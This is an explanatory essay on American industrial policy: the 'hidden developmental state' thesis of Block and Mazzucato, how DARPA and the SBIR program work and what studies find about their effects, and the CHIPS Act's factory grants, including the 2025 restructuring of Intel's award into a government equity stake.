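# The CHIPS Act and the Debate over a Hidden Developmental State in the United States

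## What a developmental state is, and the claim that America has a hidden one

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries or technologies a country has. For decades, the phrase was mainly an insult in American politics. In August 2022, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidize chip factories in the United States and about $11 billion more for chip research. Many observers saw the law as a break with a free-market tradition.

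Some sociologists and economists see less of a break. They argue that the federal government had been developing and commercializing technology for decades, through research offices and grant programs that few voters had heard of. Fred Block, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, coined the name "hidden developmental state" for this in 2008. *The Entrepreneurial State*, by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, brought a related argument to a much wider public.

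Whether America has a hidden developmental state depends on what the term means. Scholars use it fairly precisely, for a state that deliberately steers investment into chosen industries through a capable bureaucracy that works closely with firms and can discipline them. They developed this definition by studying East Asia, and the argument about America is hard to understand without that background.

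### The East Asian original

Haggard's *Developmental States* traces the concept to Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). After the war, officials at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) rationed foreign currency, licensed technology imports and directed cheap credit to the industries they wanted to build. Johnson distinguished this system from both Soviet-style planning and the "regulatory state" of the English-speaking countries, where government writes the rules of competition and leaves the outcome to the market. Japanese firms stayed private and competed hard with one another, but officials had a view about which industries the country should have in ten years and used their powers accordingly. Johnson summarized the model in four parts: a small elite bureaucracy, politicians who gave it room to act, methods that worked with the market, and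 a lead agency such as MITI.

Johnson based this account on Japan alone and was wary of applying it to other countries. He allowed that another state might adopt Japan's priorities without sharing its history, but warned that "the dangers of institutional abstraction are as great as the potential advantages."

Governments across the developing world subsidized industry, often with poor results, so subsidies alone could not explain Asia's success. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), a study of South Korea, attributed the difference to the conditions the government attached to its support. Korean firms received cheap loans from state-controlled banks and protection from imports, but they had to perform in return, above all by exporting. Exports were a good test because a protected firm can sell poor goods at home for years, while foreign customers have no reason to buy them.

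The carmaker Shinjin shows what happened to firms that fell short. It led the Korean market in the late 1960s, then lost ground to Hyundai and ran out of money after the first oil shock. The government did not rescue the owners. A state bank took over Shinjin's share of the business, which later passed to Daewoo. Shinjin failed in the market and did not miss a written quota, but other firms could still conclude that the state would preserve the industry without protecting a failing owner.

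Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) is a similar study of Taiwan, where private firms were smaller and the state relied more on public enterprises and laboratories. Wade distinguished between two kinds of industrial policy: following the market, when a government helps firms with investments they would have made anyway, and leading it, when a government brings about investments that firms would not otherwise have made. Taiwan's chip industry is an example of leading. A public laboratory licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and later spun off commercial manufacturers, including TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker. Wade's later chapter, *The Role of Industrial Policy in Developing Countries*, argues more generally that nearly all of the few non-Western economies that became rich in the past two centuries had used industrial policy to give their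 growth "directional thrust."

Economists disputed how much of the growth these policies caused. Orthodox economists credited market-conforming policies, especially in trade. The case studies cannot settle the dispute because most of them start from countries that succeeded, but they shifted the debate toward institutions. If many governments try industrial policy and few do it well, the interesting question is what the successful bureaucracies had that the others lacked.

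Peter Evans's answer was embedded autonomy, in which officials are close enough to industry to understand it and independent enough to refuse its requests. His 1995 book of that name describes "a concrete set of social ties that binds the state to society," through which officials and firms keep renegotiating goals. An agency needs those ties to know what is feasible, but if it lacks independence it ends up serving the firms it funds. The idea applies well beyond Asia. Fuchs, in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, notes that writers treat it as a condition of success for both centralized ministries and loose networks of agencies.

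### Block's argument

The United States has no equivalent of Japan's MITI, but Block (2008) argued in the *Politics & Society* article "Swimming Against the Current" that the country still had a developmental state, organized differently.

Block argues that the kind of developmental state a country needs depends on the problem it faces. A country that is catching up knows roughly what to build, because leading countries have already built the steel mills and chip plants. A central ministry can pick the target and arrange financing, a form Block called the bureaucratic developmental state. At the technological frontier, nobody knows which approach will work, so a central ministry has nothing to copy. Block's developmental network state instead relies on many small public offices, staffed by people with technical knowledge, that fund and connect researchers and firms working on new technology.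 Block and Keller (2008) drew the same contrast in *Where Do Innovations Come From?*, a companion report for a Washington think tank. Japanese officials carried out a shared plan that tied technologies to business strategies, whereas in the United States "there is no central plan for innovation" and agencies often compete to support the same technology.

The two forms are better understood as tendencies than as descriptions of any actual government. Fuchs points out that Japan's supposedly top-down officials also spent much of their time building consensus among companies and getting rivals to do research together.

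Block gave the officials in such a network four tasks.

Targeted resourcing means choosing an important technical obstacle and paying several groups to work on it. Block and Keller describe how DARPA, the Pentagon office that funds high-risk technology, did this when it sought faster microchips and quicker vaccine production. Officials renewed one group's grant because it had made progress, withheld money from another that seemed unlikely to succeed, and put a third in touch with people working on something apparently unrelated.

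Opening windows means giving people places to bring the state their own proposals and have a fair chance of funding, since good ideas also come from people whom no official thought to ask. The largest such window is the Small Business Innovation Research program, or SBIR, which reserves part of federal agencies' research budgets for small firms. The CIA opened another in 1999 with In-Q-Tel, a venture fund to which Congress gave an initial $500 million.

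Brokering means introducing scientists to other scientists, companies and investors they would not otherwise meet. The National Science Foundation's Engineering Research Centers are designed to do this. The foundation pays to start a center at a university, and the academic who runs it must then recruit companies as dues-paying sponsors. The companies have a say in the research agenda and send their own engineers to work on particular problems.

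Facilitation deals with the obstacles that remain once a technology works in principle, such as missing standards, unsettled regulation or equipment that no small firm can afford. Under the National Nanotechnology Initiative, for instance, federally funded university laboratories let companies use their facilities, so the companies didn't have to pay to build their own.

Until about 1980 most work of this kind was done in the military and space programs, and its civilian benefits were largely accidental. Competition from Japan then led Congress to pursue them deliberately. The Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980 required federal laboratories to pass their technology on to industry, and the larger ones to set up an office for the purpose. The Bayh-Dole Act of the same year let universities and small firms own the patents on inventions made with federal money, which gave them a reason to find buyers.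 Congress created SBIR in 1982. In 1984 it eased antitrust law for companies that did research jointly, and in 1986 it let government laboratories sign research agreements directly with firms. Federal money then helped launch Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, and a 1988 trade law set up the Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of risky commercial research. Although Ronald Reagan had told Americans that government was the problem, he signed all of these laws from 1982 onward.

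### Evidence from prizewinning inventions

To find out whether the new machinery mattered, Block and Keller studied the R&D 100 Awards, which a trade magazine gives each year to the hundred best new commercial products. They took three randomly chosen years from each decade between the 1970s and the 2000s, 1,200 winners in all, and worked out what sort of organization had produced each one. Private companies working without a public partner accounted for 86 percent of the American winners in 1971 and 31 percent in 2006. Fortune 500 companies acting alone won 38 awards in 1971 and two in 2006. By then federal laboratories, usually with partners, had taken the big companies' place, and firms that had at some point held SBIR grants made up about a quarter of the American winners. Block and Keller found federal funding behind 77 of the 88 American winners in 2006. In an academic version of the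 study, they drew what they called the surprising conclusion that the country "increasingly resembles a Developmental Network State."

The numbers are striking, but the sample has faults, which the two researchers acknowledge. Organizations nominate their own products, the juries like clever gadgets, and improvements to manufacturing processes rarely win. Part of the shift reflects large companies closing or narrowing their own laboratories, which would have raised the public share even if Washington had done nothing new. The larger problem is that the magazine lists who developed each product but not who funded it, so the researchers had to trace the federal money separately. Even knowing both does not show that any official chose the technology. A federal presence in 77 of the 88 inventions is consistent with a state that steers technology, but also with one that funds many projects and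 waits to see which succeed.

### Why few people noticed, and what it cost

The programs were always public. Congress created them through ordinary laws, and the agencies advertised their grants. Block's article describes them as "hidden in plain view," like the letter in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter."

Block attributes the hiding to party politics. From 1980 the dominant idea in American economic debate was what he calls market fundamentalism, the belief that markets regulate themselves and that government mostly gets in the way. Republicans who ran on that belief could keep the programs going but could hardly boast of them. Democrats kept quiet too, because praising the programs invited the charge that they wanted bureaucrats to pick winners. In *State of Innovation*, Block complained that even after the crash of 2008, President Obama kept affirming his commitment to free markets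 while putting billions into energy technology and rescuing carmakers. Wade (2017), in *The American paradox*, made the stronger claim that the state "disguised" what it did because the industrial policy label had become toxic, and did so well enough that even non-ideological scholars concluded that the United States had no industrial policy or was bad at it. Block's version seems safer because it requires only that each party had reasons to keep quiet, not that anyone planned to conceal the programs.

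There may also be an older cause. Breakthrough Institute's *Seeing the State* blames the way scholars have written economic history since Adam Smith, with merchants and inventors at the center and government at the edge. The breakthrough in making interchangeable parts came at a government armory in Springfield, but American schoolchildren learn that Eli Whitney pioneered them. Whitney had a federal contract to make rifles with interchangeable parts and could not deliver.

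Block thought that the programs' invisibility did damage. Programs without a public following have trouble defending their budgets, and the Advanced Technology Program, which Republicans in Congress attacked for more than a decade, closed in 2007. Nobody coordinates the programs as a whole, so several agencies may pay to solve the same problem while another problem gets no funding. Citizens also cannot debate the purpose of a policy they do not know exists. Block concluded that the system's ability to remain effective was "very much in doubt," and he urged progressives to defend the programs openly. Open defense might not help, however. The Advanced Technology Program had the most visible commercial purpose of the group and was attacked the most, which suggests that obscurity protected some of the others.

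Fifteen years later, Block, Keller and Negoita (2024) found in *Revisiting the Hidden Developmental State* that the apparatus had become more elaborate, with new initiatives at federal, state and local level and considerable new money from the major laws of Biden's first two years. But they also found that it had still not entered political debate outside the federal government and "remains hidden to most of the electorate." That conclusion can be disputed in the case of the CHIPS Act, and Maggor argues that industrial policy became a visible subject of political conflict under Biden.

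### Mazzucato's entrepreneurial state

Mazzucato published *The Entrepreneurial State* as a pamphlet in 2011 and as a book in 2013. The book criticizes the standard economic case for public research, which says that government should step in only where markets fail, for example by paying for basic science that no company can profit from. Mazzucato argues that American agencies went well beyond this role, funding computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology when the prospects were too uncertain for private investors. Venture capital arrived years later, after the worst of the risk had passed. On this view, the state created new markets rather than repairing existing ones.

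The iPhone is the book's best-known example. The internet grew out of a DARPA network, and GPS began as a Pentagon navigation system. Siri descends from an artificial intelligence project that DARPA funded at SRI, a research institute in California, and the multi-touch screen came from federally supported research at the University of Delaware. Mazzucato gives Apple full credit for the design and for combining these technologies, but argues that they were available because taxpayers had paid for them.

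The example is strong evidence of public investment but weaker evidence of a developmental state, because the Pentagon wanted to guide ships and missiles, not to found a smartphone industry. Block and Keller themselves describe the early civilian spinoffs of military spending, such as mainframe computers and jet airliners, as largely unintended. The laws of the 1980s are better evidence of a developmental state, since Congress wrote them to get technology into commerce.

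Mazzucato goes furthest beyond Block on money. Block's article is chiefly about how officials work and why voters fail to see them, while Mazzucato argues that the public carries the risk and private shareholders collect the reward. Two Energy Department loans illustrate this. The solar company Solyndra borrowed about $535 million with a federal guarantee and went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers took the loss. Tesla borrowed $465 million, succeeded, and repaid the loan early with interest. A venture capitalist would have owned part of Tesla and used the gain to cover the loss on Solyndra. Mazzucato therefore proposes that the state take shares, royalties or income-linked repayments when it backs a company early.

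The usual reply is that the state already holds a stake in every successful company through taxes. Mazzucato answers that multinationals, including Apple, have become very good at avoiding those taxes. A harder objection to answer is that if the state owns part of a company, officials may start to protect it and lose the independence that Evans thought essential.

Mazzucato also gives the state a more commanding role than Block does. Block's officials mostly fund projects, connect the people working on them and drop the weak ones, while Mazzucato wants government to set large public goals, shape markets toward them, and say openly that it is doing so. The essay *Making Industrial Strategy Great Again* (2026) makes the familiar complaint that American policymakers talk like Thomas Jefferson, who championed limited government, but act like Alexander Hamilton, who wanted the state to nurture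 new industries.

### Five questions for American policy

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any American program, whether it funds laboratories, chip factories or computing power for artificial intelligence. The first three come from the East Asian literature. The fourth comes from Block's concern with visibility, and the fifth from Mazzucato's concern with money. A state could fail on the last two and still be fully developmental in Johnson's sense.

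1. Does the state choose a direction? It does if officials favor particular technologies or industries over others. A general tax credit for research raises the amount of innovation and leaves its direction to firms.

2. Is there a capable agency with embedded autonomy? Its staff must know the industry well enough to judge what companies tell them, and be free enough to turn those companies down.

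3. Does the government hold firms to conditions? Conditionality means tying public support to things the firm must do, with a penalty if it does not. The alternative is de-risking, in which public money makes private investment safer and investors keep the decisions.

4. Is the policy visible and contested? Published budgets are not enough. Voters and politicians outside the agencies have to know of the policy and argue about its aims.

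5. Does the public share the returns? It may do so through upside sharing, a grant term under which a firm pays the government part of its profits above an agreed threshold, or through an equity stake, meaning shares that the government holds in the company.

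## DARPA and the small-business research program

Block and Mazzucato both rely heavily on DARPA and SBIR as examples, though the two programs have little in common. DARPA is a single small office whose staff decide for themselves what to fund. SBIR requires 11 federal agencies to spend part of their research money on small firms, and each agency applies the rule in its own way. Scholars know about DARPA mostly from case histories, while economists have been measuring SBIR's effects for more than 25 years.

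### How DARPA works

President Eisenhower founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. It has no laboratories of its own, and in 2010 it had just over a hundred staff and a budget of about $3 billion. Its most important staff are its program managers, who are scientists and engineers from universities or companies. They usually stay for three to five years and then go back. Since the early 1960s, directors have let them run their own programs. A manager can fund a group without a competition, accept an unsolicited proposal, and commit money several years ahead.

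Fuchs interviewed about fifty managers, professors and company researchers to learn how DARPA's managers used this freedom in four areas of chip research, including silicon-germanium. Adding germanium to silicon changes its bandgap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, which offered a way to make faster chips. In the 1990s Jason Woo, an engineer at UCLA, showed a DARPA manager a graph of the effect with two data points. The manager said two points weren't enough for a program and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and got a small grant. The manager then phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that IBM had been looking at the same thing, and gave Meyerson about $2 million.

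The manager also knew the work of Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded the chip-materials company Amberwave. Fitzgerald and Meyerson had never published or patented anything together, and leading scientists tend to keep early results to themselves. DARPA made the people it funded present their work to one another at workshops, so Fitzgerald and Meyerson learned what the other was doing.

DARPA managers sometimes funded competing teams. For chips built on a film of silicon over an insulator, one manager funded IBM to develop a thick film and Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center at MIT, to develop a thin one, and both worked. Another manager funded six teams on one problem, explaining that if only four were funded and all of them failed, "maybe you left the wrong two out."

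DARPA's managers count on companies to bring a technology to market, which the agency does not pay for. In Fuchs's interviews, they describe the grant as a signal as much as a subsidy. One manager recalled that DARPA's funding gave IBM the validation it needed to spend its own money. The same manager said that repeated approaches to Intel eventually reached the board, which set up a division.

DARPA made its process for stopping projects more formal under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. Teams now faced "go/no-go" reviews, typically after six to nine months, and lost their funding if they missed technical targets set in advance. One program, which aimed to use light to move data within a chip, gave teams nine months to demonstrate working devices before a two-year second phase. Tether also cut the universities' share of the budget by nearly half and often made start-ups and professors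 join teams led by large companies. Computer scientists complained that the old DARPA was dead. Fuchs disagrees, arguing that managers kept the same methods but now used them to coordinate an industry that had split into many specialized firms.

Fuchs's study is good evidence of how DARPA operates, but weak evidence of how much difference it makes. Fuchs picked four technologies that had either reached production or looked promising, which leaves out the failures, and much of the evidence comes from managers describing their own successes. Meyerson's group was already studying silicon-germanium when DARPA called, so IBM might have gone ahead anyway, perhaps more slowly. Some of the companies were also unimpressed. A researcher at one computer maker told Fuchs that most of the company's DARPA-funded work had never produced anything of commercial value, though it may have helped the industry.

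### How SBIR works

Congress created SBIR in 1982 to stimulate innovation, use small firms for federal research, bring disadvantaged people into technology, and get more federally funded research onto the market. Any agency that spends $100 million or more a year on outside research must reserve 3.2 percent of that money for the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The largest agencies reserve another 0.45 percent for a smaller related program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), which funds small firms' joint projects with universities and other research institutions. SBIR awards came to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2022.

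A firm in the SBIR program moves through up to three phases. Phase I pays for a feasibility study, currently up to $305,000. Phase II pays up to $2 million for development, and only firms that have made progress in Phase I can expect to win it. In Phase III, the firm sells its product to private customers or the government, without SBIR funding. The Pentagon often buys what its SBIR firms develop, but the Energy Department does not, so an energy firm has to find customers elsewhere.

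The program's terms are generous. A firm must have fewer than 500 employees and majority American ownership, but it does not have to contribute its own money, and the government takes no shares or patents. The main burden is the application, which can occupy one or two employees for two months.

The awards are also small, including those made for the CHIPS effort. In 2024 the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited small firms to propose better ways of measuring and testing chips, and expected to spend up to about $54 million. It made 17 Phase I awards of roughly $280,000 each. They totaled about $4.8 million, and the CHIPS Act's factory fund is about 8,000 times that amount. NIST planned to consider all 17 firms in spring 2025 for Phase II awards of up to $1.91 million each. In May 2026 officials still had not decided whether to offer any, according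 to the Government Accountability Office's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026).

SBIR operates under temporary authority that Congress must renew, and that authority expired on September 30, 2025. Members were still arguing about foreign influence, eligibility and how to get more products to market. The lapse froze billions of dollars, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). President Trump signed a renewal on April 13, 2026, extending the program's authority to September 30, 2031. By late June the Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding contracts again, as Host (2026) reported in *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts*.

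The new law tightens security checks on applicants and, from fiscal 2027, requires agencies to limit how many proposals a firm can submit. It also lets the biggest agencies make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to firms that have already won a Phase II award. The firm must match the money dollar for dollar from private investors or other federal programs. The program's usual ceiling is $2 million, so the larger awards move SBIR a little closer to backing particular companies as they grow.

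### Does the money change anything?

Block and Keller's prize count cannot show what federal funding did, because that requires some idea of what would have happened without it. Even if all 77 of the federally funded winners in 2006 would have found private money had Washington turned them down, the count would still be 77.

In an early study of the awards' effect, published in 1999, the economist Josh Lerner paired SBIR winners with similar firms that had not won and followed both groups for a decade. The winners grew faster, mostly in places that already had plenty of venture capital. But firms that look alike in a database may differ in ways that reviewers can see. If agencies are good at spotting promising firms, the winners would have grown faster even without the awards. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Energy* (2020) credits this objection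 to another economist, Scott Wallsten.

In his own study, published in 2000, Wallsten tried to avoid the problem by using differences in how much award money was available to each firm. He found that firms that won awards cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar they received, so the public was paying for work that would have happened anyway.

The most convincing answer so far comes from *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), a study of Energy Department awards. It relies on how the department picks winners, which *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) explains at more length. Officials announce a competition on a narrow topic, such as solar-powered water desalination, and on average 11 firms apply. The officials rank the firms, partly based on written reviews by outside scientists, and send the list to a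 separate office, which decides how many awards to make (1.7 on average). The officials do not know how many firms will win when they rank them.

Suppose the office makes two awards. The firms ranked second and third are probably much alike, but one gets $150,000 and the other gets nothing. One pair is weak evidence, since either firm might have been lucky. Howell therefore compared firms on either side of the award cutoff in all the competitions that two of the department's offices held between 1995 and 2013, which drew more than 4,500 applicants. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, relies on the fact that which firms win is almost random close to the cutoff.

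A Phase I award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 percent to about 19 percent, so about nine more firms found investors for every 100 awards. Those 100 awards cost $15 million, or about $1.7 million for each additional firm that attracted venture capital. The award also increased winners' employment by about 19 percent, their revenue by 15 percent, and the wages they paid by about 11 percent.

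The effect on patents is less certain. Howell weights each patent by how often later patents cite it, a rough measure of importance. On that measure, the 2019 report puts the gain at about 250 percent, while the National Academies give the 2017 finding as at least 30 percent. Both figures show a gain, but neither is strong evidence of its size.

Howell's and Wallsten's results can both be right. Awards helped most when firms were young or had trouble raising money. A firm with no money for research has no spending to cut when it receives a grant, whereas a richer firm can replace its own spending with the grant and do no more research than before. Howell concluded that the awards helped because they paid for building and testing a prototype, and probably not because they worked as a stamp of approval for investors. DARPA's managers told Fuchs the opposite about their own grants, but they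 were often dealing with IBM and Intel, which could afford a prototype and needed a reason to build one.

Phase II looks much worse than Phase I. An award of up to $1 million, as much as six or seven Phase I awards, had no detectable effect on jobs, revenue or wages. It doubled citation-weighted patents, but that effect faded once Howell included firms that had won before. Because each competition had few Phase II applicants, Howell had to compare winners and losers directly. This method tends to overstate the program's benefits, since winners are usually the better firms, so the lack of detectable growth is a bad sign. One explanation is that stronger firms were less likely to apply. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell notes that almost 40 percent of Phase I winners never sought Phase II and that those that did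 tended to be the weaker firms.

Howell compares firms within each competition, so the results don't show whether the department chose the right topics. They apply to firms near the award cutoff in two energy offices and might not hold for the strongest applicants or for other agencies.

*Opening up Military Innovation*, a later paper by Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, studied SBIR topics more directly. The Air Force had begun running open SBIR competitions, in which firms proposed whatever they thought it could use, alongside conventional ones, in which officials described the technology they wanted. The paper again compared firms just above and below the cutoff, and found that winning an open award made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to sell technology to the military. Conventional awards had neither effect, but they made firms more likely to win further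 SBIR awards.

This finding weakens the case for having officials steer technology in detail and lends some support to Block's idea of opening windows. It is not conclusive, because the Energy Department's topics were also narrow and its Phase I awards worked. The Air Force may have written poor topics, or attracted firms that had come to rely on them for income.

Repeat winners are controversial. In Howell's data, each earlier SBIR award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20 percent, and seven companies had each applied more than 50 times. In *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern defend repeat winners, arguing that the Pentagon needs small firms with experience of its peculiar requirements. They add that the Pentagon's SBIR firms eventually attract more than four dollars of other defense funding for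 every SBIR dollar. All three took part in the official reviews they cite, and the four-to-one figure has the same weakness as the prize count, since some of those firms would have won defense contracts anyway. Their argument about experience is reasonable, but it supports SBIR as a way to supply the military rather than to develop new industries.

### Was any of it planned?

Some critics accept that public money lay behind important technologies but deny that this reflects well on the state's judgment. Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, argues that Mazzucato confuses lucky by-products with intended results. DARPA paid for the network that became the internet, but it was not planning for online shopping. The student whose work led to the iPhone's touch screen had a National Science Foundation scholarship, as about 2,000 others do every year, but the scholarship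 was not intended to produce a phone. Government spending grew during the twentieth century from about a tenth of the economy to more than 40 percent in most Western countries. With spending that high, Mingardi argues, it would be surprising if none of the money had ended up near an important invention.

Mingardi is even more critical of SBIR, saying it amounts to "forcing some public bodies to sign checks" and complaining that Mazzucato's book does not name one technology that took off because of it. Mingardi and the economist Deirdre McCloskey made the case at greater length in their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State*.

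Mazzucato replies that a state can set a direction without foreseeing the product. In passages that Mingardi quotes, Mazzucato describes public investments that "picked" directions, built networks and brought public and private efforts together, and says that after the Second World War officials deliberately looked for commercial as well as military uses. On this view, DARPA chose a problem, such as how to link distant computers, and deserves credit for organizing people to solve it. Mazzucato adds that one reason governments often fail is that they attempt harder things than companies do.

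The critics are right about the iPhone, because if the state gets credit for every later use of its research, almost any research budget counts as industrial policy. Their argument is weaker for DARPA's chip programs. In the 1990s, DARPA's managers were trying to make chips faster and to get large manufacturers to adopt the results, and silicon-germanium did go into commercial production. Calling that a by-product of defense spending seems wrong, even if IBM might have developed the technology without DARPA.

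SBIR was also created deliberately, as the aims of the 1982 law show. Howell's study provides the evidence that critics say is missing that the program works, at least for Phase I. But it does not establish Mazzucato's view of the state, because the awards helped most where firms were short of money. The standard market-failure theory predicts this result, and Mazzucato considers that theory too modest an account of what the state does. A government could get Howell's results by giving small sums to competent firms that banks and investors overlook, without any particular view about the future of energy.

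One of Mingardi's objections remains unanswered. Money spent on SBIR is not available for anything else, and a study that compares winning and losing applicants does not show whether the same $4.4 billion would have done more good if it had gone to university laboratories or stayed with taxpayers.

### The five questions

1. Does the state choose a direction? DARPA does, because its managers decide which technical problems to attack. With SBIR, each agency writes its own topics. The Small Business Administration coordinates the paperwork, but nobody decides what the topics should add up to.

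2. Is there a capable agency with embedded autonomy? DARPA's managers know their fields and can drop a team, though they come from the community they fund and usually return to it. SBIR has no single agency. The Energy Department protects itself fairly well by having one office rank the firms and another draw the line.

3. Does the government hold firms to conditions? At DARPA, a team that misses its targets can lose its funding. SBIR is looser. NIST, for example, paid its 17 chip firms at the time of the award, with no milestones attached. A firm that does badly may not win Phase II, but it keeps what it has received.

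4. Is the policy visible and contested? Congress fought over SBIR for long enough to shut it down for six months, so it is hardly secret. But the fight was over who should qualify and how to keep foreign adversaries out, and very little of it concerned which technologies the country should develop. On that point Block's description still holds.

5. Does the public share the returns? Not directly. SBIR takes no equity, and DARPA's return is technology that the military can use. Taxpayers gain only through taxes on successful firms and through whatever the inventions are worth to everyone else.

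## The CHIPS Act's factory subsidies

The CHIPS Act is much larger than the small-business program. Intel alone was awarded $7.865 billion. The Act also supports a different activity, since most of its money is for fabs, the factories that make chips, rather than for research or prototypes.

### Grants, loans and a tax credit

Most of the $39 billion that Congress provided for factories and equipment goes out as grants. The Commerce Department can use $6 billion of it to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. Congress later reserved another $3.5 billion for the Secure Enclave, a program to supply advanced chips to the military and intelligence agencies. Foreign companies may apply, but they have to build in the United States.

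The Act also created a tax credit, originally worth 25 percent of what a company invests in a qualifying chip factory. Trump's 2025 tax law raised the rate to 35 percent for property that enters service after that year, according to Thomson Reuters. To claim it, companies must start construction by December 31, 2026, and members of both parties have been pushing to extend the credit.

The tax credit can be worth much more to a company than its grant. Intel estimates that its American expansion will cost more than $100 billion, so its grant covered less than 8 percent of the cost, while the credit covers 25 or 35 percent of any spending that qualifies. Officials choose who gets a grant, but any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim the credit.

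### The original terms

According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, each project that receives a grant has its own milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. Commerce pays after the company proves it has met one.

A company faces no penalty for missing a milestone's anticipated completion date, but if it misses the later due date, it loses the payment for that milestone. If the company has not finished the whole project by the clawback date, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid.

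Companies also made commitments to their workers, including paid training. Some had to take part in a federal apprenticeship program, and the Biden administration required recipients to offer affordable childcare.

By July 2025, Commerce had also negotiated upside-sharing agreements for 27 of the 40 projects it had funded. According to GAO, Commerce did not expect the agreements to raise money for taxpayers. They were meant to make companies forecast their profits honestly. A company that wants a large grant has a reason to make its project look barely profitable, but under upside sharing, it may have to give the government part of any profit above its forecast.

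Suppose a company expects a fab to earn $4 billion over ten years but tells Commerce to expect $2 billion. The project looks weak, so officials add $500 million to the grant. Under the contract, the company must hand over 40 percent of any profits above $2.5 billion, which is $500 million more than its forecast. The fab then earns $4 billion, $1.5 billion over the threshold, and the company owes $600 million. With an honest forecast, it would have received the smaller grant but owed nothing, leaving it $100 million better off. At a rate of 20 percent, it would owe only $300 million, and the low forecast would have gained it $200 million.

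### What the money has bought

The Commerce Department signed most of the awards before Biden left office. By January 2025 it had funded 40 projects at 19 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. By July 2026 the total was 49 projects at 24 companies.

Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, or 42 percent of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded by then. That total is weak evidence of how the milestone system worked, because $7.865 billion of it went to Intel, mostly after Commerce had dropped Intel's remaining milestones. All the other companies together had received about $5.2 billion.

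Excluding Intel, GAO found that 11 companies had completed 24 milestones, about half by the anticipated date and all by the due date. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them behind schedule. None of the unfinished milestones had reached its due date, so Commerce has not yet had to decide whether to withhold a company's money.

Progress at the four largest recipients has been uneven:

- TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona fab in late 2024. By March 2025 it had committed to invest $165 billion in the United States.
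- Intel expected its newest Arizona fab to start high-volume production by the end of 2025. Its Ohio site, announced in 2022 as a $20 billion investment, has been a disappointment, with what Fortune (2025) called repeated delays. In early 2025 Intel moved the expected start of production there to 2030 or 2031.
- Samsung first planned to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024 and later moved the date to 2026.
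- Micron seems to be the company, unnamed by GAO, that put back two projects by two years so that it could add a third elsewhere and open it sooner. Micron announced in 2025 that it would build a second Idaho fab ahead of its New York ones.

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) reports that companies expect to finish the first 40 projects by 2033. Only one was complete when the audit came out in December 2025, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

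It is also hard to know how much of this construction the Act caused. Intel announced the Ohio site before Congress passed the law, and Biden praised the plan in the 2022 State of the Union address while urging Congress to act, though Intel may have been counting on the subsidy. In Wade's terms, the government may have followed the market at some sites and led it at others, and the number of fabs doesn't show which. Howell could compare thousands of small firms on either side of an award cutoff, but there are only 24 CHIPS companies, and few others in the world could build what TSMC or Micron is building, so there is no similar comparison group.

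Commerce has recently shifted its awards away from chip factories. Of the nine projects it added between August 2025 and July 2026, seven are for critical minerals, metals and magnets. The largest recipient, USA Rare Earth, won $277 million in grants and a $1.3 billion loan for a Texas mine and for plants in Oklahoma and South Carolina. In return, it gave Commerce equity valued at $277 million, plus warrants (rights to buy more shares at a set price). Commerce had not considered equity when it set the size of earlier awards.

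### The Intel deal

The Commerce Department agreed in November 2024 to fund Intel projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Intel's finance chief called the contract "ironclad" a few days later. By March 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and the Trump administration had paused the rest to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

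On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later, and Trump said afterward that he had asked Tan for 10 percent of the company. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then made Intel an offer. A lawsuit has made public Intel's notes of a call with Shapiro, and *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what WIRED found in them. Shapiro told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," and said that the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro added that the board was free to refuse, but that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. The directors recorded that the terms were unattractive and approved the deal two days later.

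The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million Intel shares, a 9.9 percent stake, at $20.47 each. Of that, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from the Secure Enclave program. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies.

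In exchange, Commerce removed the milestones that Intel had not yet met. The new contract counted Intel's six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the full amount of the award. Commerce found that Intel had already spent that much, so it immediately declared all six complete. The original award covered Ohio, where Intel was still years from making a chip. Commerce also gave up its right to claw back the first $2.2 billion or share in profits from it.

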